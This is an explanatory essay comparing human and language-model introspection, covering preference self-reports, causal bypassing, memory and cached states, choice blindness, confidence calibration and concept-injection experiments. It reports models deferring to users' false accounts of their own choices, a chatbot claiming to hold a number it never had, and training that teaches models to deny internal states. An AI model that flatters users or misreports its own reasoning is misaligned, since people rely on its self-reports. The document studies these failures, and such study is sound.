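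The human and model studies differ most in what the outsiders knew. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report weights for the same characters. These reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense wasn't enough to guess the weights. But the original models had seen none of the choices, while each human observer had seen all 100. The low correlations therefore can't show that a fine-tuned model knows more about its preferences than an outsider who has watched it choose.

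*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other experiments, neither about decision weights, that come closer to comparing a model with an informed observer. Their results were mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behavior and trained a second model on data about the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second could. But when other researchers asked models about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

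A fair test also needs an observer whose abilities are similar to the chooser's. The fitted weights are calculated from the choices, so anyone who could run the researchers' analysis on the same data would get them almost exactly right and beat every chooser. The human observers had to judge by eye. A language model that could write and run its own code could do the analysis instead, so an observer shown the choices could easily outperform a model that had real access to its preferences.

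### Where accurate reports come from

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise a problem that affects their own experiment. Fine-tuning a model on Macbeth's choices might change how the model chooses for Macbeth and, separately, store a description of Macbeth as someone who likes dark condos. The model could then answer correctly by reciting the description, even if the description played no part in its choices. They call this *causal bypassing*.

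People can do something similar. Morris and Plunkett give the example of someone who correctly reports using a common mental shortcut, but only because they had read in a popular psychology book that people generally use it.

Researchers can look for this inside an open model, whereas a correlation between choices and reports can't show whether it has happened. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They calculated a correlation for each character and averaged the results, as in the human study.

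Early in training, the largest model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. When it had trained three times as long, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although it had never seen an example of a correct report. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

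The score of 0.83 is very close to the human results for homes, but the researchers averaged 24 reports for each character before comparing them with the choices, which removes much of the random variation that would lower a person's score. They also used five features instead of nine. In one further run, they let the model write a chain of thought before answering, and its early reports were much better.

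Atkinson and colleagues looked at where the model stored the preferences to find out what had changed during training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The version that reported its preferences accurately seemed to store them five or six layers earlier than the version that didn't. The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores it early enough for later layers to use.

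They tested this idea on a medium-sized model with 40 layers, which couldn't report its preferences accurately after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but stayed poor when they trained only later layers.

They then made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. Both models in a pair made the right choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers measured how much each newly trained part of the model contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions for both tasks, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and checked how well the model did the other. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate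 ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, and it makes causal bypassing less likely for these models as a group. But it doesn't show that the models observe themselves deciding, because a single stored preference could produce both the choice and the report, as settled views about heart disease could in the prediction tests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly argues that the models in the original experiment may have been retrieving a fact about themselves instead of monitoring a decision.

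The scores of the accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report depends on its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that is right about itself for the wrong reason. This is a real possibility, though the phrase stretches the usual meaning of confabulation.

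Another approach is to train models so that a report can be right only if it depends on the internal state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by altering internal signals, such as the activity of individual neurons, while a model learns to report them. The reports improved, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. But the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training, so it was still far from a general ability to introspect.

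### What equal scores leave open

The accuracy of self-explanations varies among both people and language models. Atkinson and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-4 with various settings. Some versions of the largest model reported their preferences accurately and others badly, though all of them had learned to choose well. People's accuracy also varied widely, both between individuals and between homes and films. A low score for one model after one kind of training is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often people explain themselves inaccurately.

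What a high score shows doesn't transfer easily either. A person who scores 0.83 may have noticed what she was weighing up as she chose, or she may have known her own tastes for years. A model's reports may earn the same score because they draw on the preference that guides its choices, or because they repeat a description it learned alongside that preference. To tell these apart in a model, researchers can switch off part of it and see whether the choices and the reports change together. They can't do that to someone choosing a home. They would have to change her preference from outside, as with the visual cue that Morris and colleagues suggest, and see whether her explanation changes too.

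## Memory: what the explainer can still consult

The people choosing homes could remember their choices when they reported their weights, but GPT-4o had no record of its choices. An explainer may give a false explanation because it never had the relevant information or because it had the information and lost it. People and language models lose different information at different times, so forgetting could explain a person's mistake without explaining a similar mistake by a model.

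### What remains after an answer

People who explain a choice after a delay have to reconstruct it from long-term memory, and later events can distort what they remember, as happened to the essay writers who misremembered their old opinions.

A language model doesn't have to reconstruct a conversation from memory, because the software gives it the text again at every turn. The software also *caches* (stores) many of the intermediate values the model computed for earlier words. The model can therefore use these values when it explains its answer, although it may not.

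Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the text and the weights completely determine the cached states. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the software's random draw picks B. The states behind those percentages remain available, but only the letter "B" records the draw. If a user asks why the model chose B, a list of B's merits is incomplete because it leaves out the random draw.

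Many systems also delete a model's chain of thought after each turn. The software then recomputes the states for the answer from text without the reasoning, so they no longer match the original computation. Some newer systems keep the reasoning, and recent Claude models do so by default.

| When someone asks | What a person can consult | What a language model can consult |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | A few items in working memory | Every word so far, and cached states |
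| Later in the same conversation | Whatever they can recall, partly rebuilt | The same words and states, except for any text the software has removed |
| In a new conversation | Long-term memory | Nothing from the old conversation, unless someone saved or copied it |

Because the weights hold no record of past conversations, developers add external memory. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user and insights from earlier chats. An agent that writes its reasons in a file can later reread them word for word, which most people can't do unless they also wrote theirs down. But rereading the notes doesn't make them more faithful than when the agent wrote them, and it doesn't restore the internal states behind the original decision.

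### Keeping a number in mind

Working memory lets people keep something in mind without saying it. Kocakir and Ugurdag tested whether a chatbot could do this using Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number for the other player to guess. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

In five number-guessing games played in November 2026, ChatGPT Voice said each time that it had chosen a number, then contradicted its own answers. The first contradiction in each game came between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said that it had forgotten the number. There was probably no number to forget, because the model has nowhere to store one that it hasn't said. The exception would be if the system keeps hidden reasoning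 between turns, which OpenAI hasn't documented for its voice product.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a similar conversation, in which GPT-5.1 claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word. When the user paused the game and asked for complete honesty, the model replied that it had no word and that its earlier claim was "role-play, not an actual stored state." The reply describes such systems well, but the model could have produced it without introspection, since it could have learned from its training text that chatbots have no hidden place to store a word.

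A host without a number can also avoid contradictions. At each turn, it has to pick a reply that leaves at least one number consistent with everything it has said. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host, and the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real number. Likewise, a model that gives the same reason for a choice throughout a conversation may be rereading its first explanation each time, so its consistency isn't evidence that it had that reason when it chose.

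Real models have trouble sustaining this. A simulated host that took the earlier replies into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. In other experiments that Kocakir and Ugurdag cite, models stayed consistent when they could retain their private reasoning between turns, but this used about ten times as much text as keeping explicit notes.

Psychologists often test working memory with the *n-back* task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. The task gets harder as *n* increases because people have to hold more letters in mind and keep updating them. Researchers have given the same task to language models, but a model has the entire series in its context window, so a mistake can't mean that a letter is no longer available. It may mean that the model misunderstood the instructions, a possibility that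 *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) raises in its title. A score that falls as *n* increases is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything like human working memory.

### Traces that the words don't show

In the number games, the model had never made a decision, so the cached states had none to preserve. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can use information that is in those states but not in the words. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, a fixed opening exchange. While the software computed the cached states for this exchange, they altered the model's internal activity to push it toward a concept, such as love or death. They then stopped altering the activity and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept.

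The words were the same with or without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cached states. When the researchers simply asked, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When they also gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. With another prompt, the model's internal activity often revealed which of nine concepts they had injected, almost always for programming but never for cats or bread.

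A model's denial can be misleading. Even when the model was likely to answer "no", its later layers contained a strong signal for "yes", which weakened just before the output. But the document that helped this model lowered the accuracy of a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

What Qwen detected is also unclear. It did about as well when the prompt wrongly said the researchers had changed its weights. The injection also changed its answers to some unrelated questions that it often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, though never by as much as the largest change on the questions about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention on its internal states. The experiment shows that information can survive in cached states and affect what a model later says about itself, even when that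 information appears nowhere in the text. But an injected concept isn't a reason for a choice, so the experiment doesn't show that models consult cached states when they explain themselves.

### Swapped choices in people and models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the card trick with swapped photographs for both people and models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), close to the 87% in the original experiment.

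One participant preferred an accurate answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But explanations like this were a minority. Wu sorted all 200 by which response they described:

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A report of the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
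| Reasons that fitted the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did the sorting, and Wu then had it checked by hand. If the sorting is roughly right, people who missed a swap were more likely to describe the response they had really chosen than the one in front of them. They may have written from memory without rereading the page. If so, they missed the swap because they didn't look, and their reasons could still have been true. Some people also noticed more than they said at the time. Nine who hadn't reported any swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. So we can't treat the 91% figure, which counts missed or unreported swaps, as a rate of confabulation.

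Wu then gave fifteen models 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose one response from each pair and gave its reasons. In the next message, the user calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had picked B. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

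The models still had both responses, their own choice and usually their reasons in the context window. To detect the error, they only had to compare "Choice: B" with "you preferred Response A". The people saw a single response with no label and had only their memory to compare it with. The results therefore don't show that most models know their own choices better than people do. A matched test would either leave both responses on the page with the person's choice marked, or delete the first exchange before telling the model what it had supposedly chosen, so that even a perfect reasoner would have no record with which to contradict the user.

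In another version, the models gave the letter of their choice without reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. According to Wu's abstract, removing the reasoning makes this kind of blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", but that is an extreme case. Six models detected nearly all the false accounts with or without their reasons, and one accepted fewer when its reasons were missing.

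The letter DeepSeek-R1 had chosen was still in its context window, but its reasons were gone, including the chain of thought it normally writes, which Wu removed. Its mistake was therefore more like finding "I chose B" in one's own handwriting and going along with someone who says "you chose A" than like forgetting which face one had picked.

Some models accepted a false account of their choice even when their original reasons were still in the conversation. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that response B was better because it tried to steer the discussion toward a solution. After the user wrongly said it had chosen A, it wrote that B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent". The model could still read its first answer, so memory loss can't explain the reversal. It may have been deferring to the user, as models often do when users openly pressure them. Wu also found that models were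 more likely to accept the false account when their original preference was weak, which fits this explanation.

### An answer labeled as the model's own

A written record can also make a model stick to its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt let it change its answer, often after advice that supposedly came from another model. The researchers left the first answer visible in some versions of this prompt and replaced it with "xx" in others.

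The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones.

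The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. This time Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect had disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model was trying to stay consistent with itself. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had not said this about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may therefore have discounted the answer because it seemed unreliable, not because it came from another model. A cleaner test would describe the accuracy of both sources in the same way.

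The researchers did rule out simple copying. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes inserted the wrong answer as if the model had given it. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed 74.5% of these false answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it must have processed the question again. But it kept about a quarter of the false answers.

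A model can identify an answer as its own by where the answer appears in the text, so anyone who can edit the text can change the apparent author. Control over the text also let Kumaran and colleagues measure a model's confidence in its first answer and then have it answer again with no trace of the first attempt. They couldn't do this with people, because hiding someone's answer doesn't make them forget it.

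### Patients who forgot their choices

People with amnesia come closest to that condition. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 patients who had great difficulty forming new memories they could consciously recall, and 12 people of similar age without amnesia. Each participant ranked 15 art prints, later chose between two pairs of them, and then ranked all 15 again.

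After choosing, people tend to rate what they chose more highly and what they rejected less highly. Psychologists often explain this as an effort to make their attitudes fit their behavior. The patients moved the chosen prints up by an average of 1.13 places and the rejected ones down by 1.20, a combined shift of 2.33. The comparison group's shift was 1.98. But the patients didn't remember their choices. When they correctly recognized a print from the choice, they could say whether they had chosen or rejected it only 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison group was right 91% of the time.

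If this result is correct, a person could like a picture partly because they chose it, but be unable to say so because they have forgotten choosing it. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' attitudes may have changed at the moment of choice, while the choice was still in working memory. In that case, the new attitude would still have outlasted the memory, even if forming it required some memory.

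*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) raised a more serious objection. Suppose a woman ranks a harbor print seventh and a garden print ninth, then chooses the garden. No ranking measures taste perfectly, and her choice suggests that her ranking underrated the garden. If she ranks the prints again, the garden will probably move up even if her taste has never changed. In the usual experiment, this would count as a change caused by choosing.

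Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having some participants rank the prints twice before choosing. The prints these people later chose and rejected had already shifted apart by a combined 1.75 places between the rankings, although a choice can't affect an earlier ranking. The shift was 2.20 places for people who chose after the first ranking but before the second, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, the shift was 0.94 places for those who chose after both rankings and 1.94 for those who chose before the second. That difference was not quite statistically significant, so choosing may have some real effect on preferences.

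Their objection applies to the amnesia study. People who haven't yet made a choice can't remember it either, and they showed the same kind of shift as the patients. Lieberman and colleagues had also asked participants to rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between any of them, and found almost no shift. But nobody knew which of those prints the participants would have chosen, so this comparison doesn't remove the problem.

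*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* defends the idea that choosing changes preferences. It cites a 2010 experiment in which participants believed they had made choices that the experimenter had fixed in advance. Their preferences still shifted, and a choice they didn't make can't have revealed what they already liked. This is good evidence that people's liking for something can change because they believe they chose it. It doesn't show that the change can happen without memory, since these participants hadn't forgotten their supposed choices.

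*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) addressed that question with the corrected design. Twelve patients with milder memory problems and a matched group of healthy people rated holiday destinations twice, and chose between similarly rated ones either before or after the second rating. In both groups, choosing before the second rating affected the ratings only when people later remembered the choice. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) had already found this link in healthy people.

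The newer result isn't decisive either. If choosing Lisbon over Prague made someone like Lisbon more, they could use that preference to guess correctly which one they chose, and the researchers could mistake the guess for a memory. Chammat and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring correct answers about both destinations. A stricter analysis also took into account whether people felt that they remembered. These measures reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

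The 2001 experiment therefore no longer gives us good reason to think that a choice someone has forgotten can still change their preferences, and the later evidence suggests that it can't. Neither study had patients explain their preferences, so we don't know whether they would have invented reasons or said they had none.

### Which failures come from forgetting

Forgetting is a good explanation when people get wrong something they once knew. The essay writers had known their old opinions, and the people holding the wrong photograph had known which face they picked. Careful interviews about how they chose helped the photograph group notice many more of the swaps. But forgetting is probably only part of the explanation for the missed swaps, since many of Wu's participants failed to report a swap yet gave reasons that fitted their real choice.

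A model can lose information too, usually because text is removed. The software may delete its chain of thought, cut the beginning of a long conversation to make room, or start a new session. The model then has to infer a likely reason from what is left, much as a person might after a week. People's memories can also change while they still have them, whereas a conversation in a context window stays the same unless someone edits it or the software replaces it with a summary. A summary is more like human memory, because if it leaves out a hint, the model can't mention that hint in later explanations.

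Researchers could measure the effect of this loss by asking a model to explain the same answers with its chain of thought kept and with it deleted, then checking both sets of explanations against a known cause. The equivalent for people would be to ask some to explain their answers immediately and others after a delay. If people and models both became less accurate in the same way, that would be some evidence that both tend to fill gaps with plausible reasons, but it wouldn't mean they had lost the information in the same way.

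Many of the best-known human failures don't involve forgetting. If the shoppers never noticed that position influenced them, they had nothing to forget. The half of P.S.'s brain that produced speech had never received the picture of the snow. The students who answered "Tide" could still recall the words "ocean" and "moon" but didn't connect those words with their answer.

A language model with a hint in its context window is in a similar position to those students. The hint is still available to it, and it may even have written about the hint in its thinking text, but its explanation gives another reason. Memory loss can't account for the similarity, because neither the students nor the model had lost the relevant words. The students didn't know how those words had affected them. For a model, some information about how the hint affected it may still be in the cached states, where researchers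 can look for it and test whether the explanation uses it.

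## Metacognition: tests of whether a system monitors itself

The students who answered "Tide" didn't notice that the words they had memorized were influencing them. Noticing would have taken metacognition. Psychologists often measure metacognition by asking people how confident they are, and researchers have used the same method on language models. But knowing that an answer is probably right is different from knowing why one gave it. A person can be 95% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing where they learned it, or know that they chose an answer because a friend suggested it without knowing whether the friend was right.

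### Measuring what confidence is worth

Suppose a woman studies 100 words, then sees them mixed with 100 new ones and has to say whether each word is old or new. She says "old" to 80 of the old words, a hit rate of 0.80, and to 20 of the new ones, a false alarm rate of 0.20. Psychologists measure her ability to tell the two kinds of word apart with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

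where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. If she were only guessing, her two rates would be equal and d′ would be 0.

After each answer, she also says whether she feels sure. She feels sure about 87 of her 160 right answers and 10 of her 40 wrong ones. An ideal judge's confidence would reflect all the evidence behind each answer. On the usual assumptions, an ideal judge with an equally good memory who felt sure about 87 of the right answers would feel sure about only six or seven of the wrong ones. The woman's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as that of an ideal judge with a weaker memory, with a d′ of about 1.26.

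That figure is her *meta-d′*. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) defines it as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 1.26 / 1.68 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information her answers used, and a lower ratio means it reflects only part of that information. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if people often realize just after answering that they have made a mistake.

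Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't show that she knows why she answered as she did. The calculation uses only her answers, whether they were right, and how sure she felt. She might feel sure because a word seemed familiar, without knowing what made it familiar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites Asher Koriat's finding that people's apparent insight into their own memories often comes from shallow cues such as familiarity. A language model that copied its answers from a leaked key could also have an excellent ratio, if its confidence was high when it had the key and low when it didn't. It could still explain every answer with made-up reasoning.

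### Confidence in people and models

A person who says they are 75% sure of every answer, and gets 75% of them right, has perfect *calibration*. But their confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, so they have no *sensitivity*. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use these two measures to compare people with models. They report a sensitivity of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence ratings would score 0.5. The model was also overconfident.

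In the most direct comparison they describe, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie gave people and models the same task in 2024. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence sometimes distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Today's leading models are well ahead of the models from that time, so the similarity may not have lasted.

People and models with similar scores may also be confident for different reasons. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may be overconfident partly because of their training data. Developers also train models to give responses that people prefer, and people tend to dislike expressions of uncertainty. A model could therefore have learned to sound sure from human writing and ratings, even if people are overconfident for other reasons.

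Researchers can also read a model's confidence directly from the probability it gives to each possible answer. Studies consistently find that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model states in words. The model therefore contains some information about its likely accuracy that is missing from its stated confidence. Researchers can't read a person's confidence this way, but they can infer it from behavior, as they do with rats that wait longer for a reward after a choice that is likely to be right.

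Steyvers and Peters also find a possible similarity in how confidence arises in people and models. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree. Koriat has proposed that people do something similar in their heads, feeling sure when the answers that come to mind agree. But people are thought to form a separate assessment of their own thinking, which models may not do unless prompted. People also use cues that a model may lack, such as how long an answer took to come to mind.

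Newer work has tried to calculate the meta-d′ ratio for models. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* tested four models on trivia questions and found that each model's results differed substantially between subject areas. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that the ratio cannot properly be calculated from open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", because they have no equivalent of "old" and "new" and so produce no hits or false alarms from which to calculate d′. Researchers who calculate d′ anyway take both it and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. An earlier version of the paper made this mistake, and the revised version instead measures how much information confidence carries about correctness. To compare a model's ratio with a person's,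 researchers would need to give both a task with two possible answers, like the word test.

### Injecting a concept

Confidence studies test whether a system can judge its answers. Concept injection tests whether a language model can report a change in its own internal activity, and because the researchers cause the change, they know what a correct report would be. The experiment usually runs like this:

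1. Researchers record the model's internal activity when it processes a request to talk about bread, then subtract its typical activity for other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for bread.
2. They add a multiple of this list to the model's activity, *h*, at one layer while it reads a question, so that the activity becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
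3. The question explains that researchers sometimes inject thoughts, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. They ask the same question without an injection, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so a model that only composed a plausible reply to that text would report injected thoughts equally often in both cases.

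Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this experiment in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two most successful Claude models reported the injection and also named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports. Detecting the injection is better evidence that a model has information about its own state than naming the concept is. Adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread on any topic, so it may name the right concept without having identified anything. But nothing about bread suggests that someone has tampered with the model, so the pattern's content doesn't explain detection in the same way.

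Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Llama model from Meta. When they injected a concept at the layer where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Across all layers, Qwen named the concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought in the few dozen trials without an injection.

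When Qwen guessed wrong, it usually said "apple" (74.8% of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had some idea of the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, like guessing "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald also changed naming more than detection in two tests. In one, they inserted the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had replied "Bread" for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection stayed about the same, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection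 was at later layers. Right guesses also came later in a reply than wrong ones. Qwen seems to have detected an injected thought early and then output "apple" unless the continuing injection pushed it toward the right word.

### What the models detect

An injection might make a model more willing to say "yes" to any question. Lederman and Mahowald checked this with questions that should always get a "no". At one setting where Qwen often detected injections, it also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injected thought in another model as often as in itself. The question about its own injected thoughts got the most "yes" answers only at some layers, and the later experiments focused on those.

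Even these comparisons can mislead, because questions differ in how likely a model is to answer "no" without an injection. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 on every question. If a model would otherwise answer "yes" 10% of the time, the rate jumps to 69%. If it would otherwise answer "yes" 0.1% of the time, as it might when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3, the rate rises only to 2%. The model would appear to detect something only in the first case, though the injection had the same effect on the odds in both. *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeated the experiment on 14 open models, attributes the shifts toward "yes" to how sure the model was of its answer without an injection. It recommends comparing the size of the effect on the odds rather than how often the answer changes.

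Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a question without a yes-or-no answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three fairly small models ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of the words, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The words themselves never changed, and the researchers scored only the first thing the model produced, so it couldn't get clues from its own reply.

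On average, the models picked the right word from the ten in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this. Random patterns of the same strength didn't have the same effect, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. The figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round. The models were also inconsistent at recognizing when nothing had happened. With one set of shuffled labels, the Llama model correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

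*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a different objection, that a model may detect something odd without detecting that it is internal. In some trials, the researchers left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, a Llama model and Google's Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in these trials, which might be reasonable given that neither option fits. But when the researchers added a third option for a manipulated prompt, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama did little better than chance and chose the injected-thought answer too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

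This objection limits what the models can be said to know, but they still detected a change, much as a person can tell that they are unwell without knowing whether the cause is a virus or something they ate. The prompt contained nothing unusual when the researchers injected a concept, so a correct detection had to depend on the model's internal activity. Zou and colleagues accept that their models may be detecting anomalies, and they count this as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reserves the term for a separate process that monitors other processing.

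The paper also reexamines experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activity. In one of these, researchers recorded a model's activity as it read sentences about right and wrong, then divided the sentences into two groups according to that activity. They showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activity. But a simple program did about as well using only a basic numerical representation of the words, taken before the model had processed them. When the labels came from an internal pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did barely better than always choosing the more common label.

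The simple program played the same role as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's applicant study, and the model had no advantage over it that would suggest access to its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that beating the program wouldn't be enough to show introspection, because a model uses its internal activity for everything it does, including things that aren't introspection, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To show that a model monitors itself, researchers would have to find a process inside it that is about its other processing and can fail independently of that processing.

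### Separate mechanisms and trained denial

Macar and colleagues looked for such a process in Gemma 3 27B. They found that some components, which they call *gates*, push the model to answer "no" when it is asked about injected thoughts. An injection activates many other components, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model reports an injected thought.

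When the researchers injected a concept but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately by beginning the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought about something. The model completed the sentence correctly 57.7% of the time with the gates quiet and 46.2% with their normal activity restored. Detection therefore depended heavily on the gates, far more than naming did. Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their task between components that affected whether a model reported a change and others that affected which word it picked.

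These findings are much more informative than a rate of correct answers, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the circuit could still be a general anomaly detector. Finding the parts that produce a report doesn't show whether they monitor the model's thinking or just respond to unusual activity.

The same study shows how much training can affect what a model reports about itself. Before developers had trained Gemma to act as an assistant, it reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not any had been injected. Afterwards, it gave no false reports but also missed most of the real injections. In experiments on another open model, the improvement came from training on pairs of better and worse responses, not from ordinary training on good examples.

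Macar and colleagues suspected that assistants also learn to deny having thoughts. They removed a pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, then repeated the experiment at a moderate strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The change may have lowered Gemma's threshold for reporting an injection without improving its ability to detect one. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. The old d′ can't be calculated exactly from a false alarm rate of 0%, but if the true rate was 0.1%, it was about 1.85.

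The results of a second method are harder to explain by willingness alone. The researchers trained a small fixed addition to the model's activity on 400 concepts, then tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points, still with no false reports. They think the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had, since the same layers remained important. Lederman and Mahowald also saw signs of hidden detection, like those in the experiment on cached states. When their models' final answer denied an injected thought, support for "yes" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times stronger than without an injection.

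Some shoppers may also have denied an influence they suspected, to avoid looking silly. But their reluctance would be limited to that one answer, whereas training can give a model a general habit of denial.

### How close is this to Nisbett and Wilson?

Lederman and Mahowald see a two-part resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, a real signal and an invented story about it. The invented story fits well, because Qwen has as little basis for saying "apple" as a shopper has for praising the quality of identical stockings, and both give the kind of answer one would expect.

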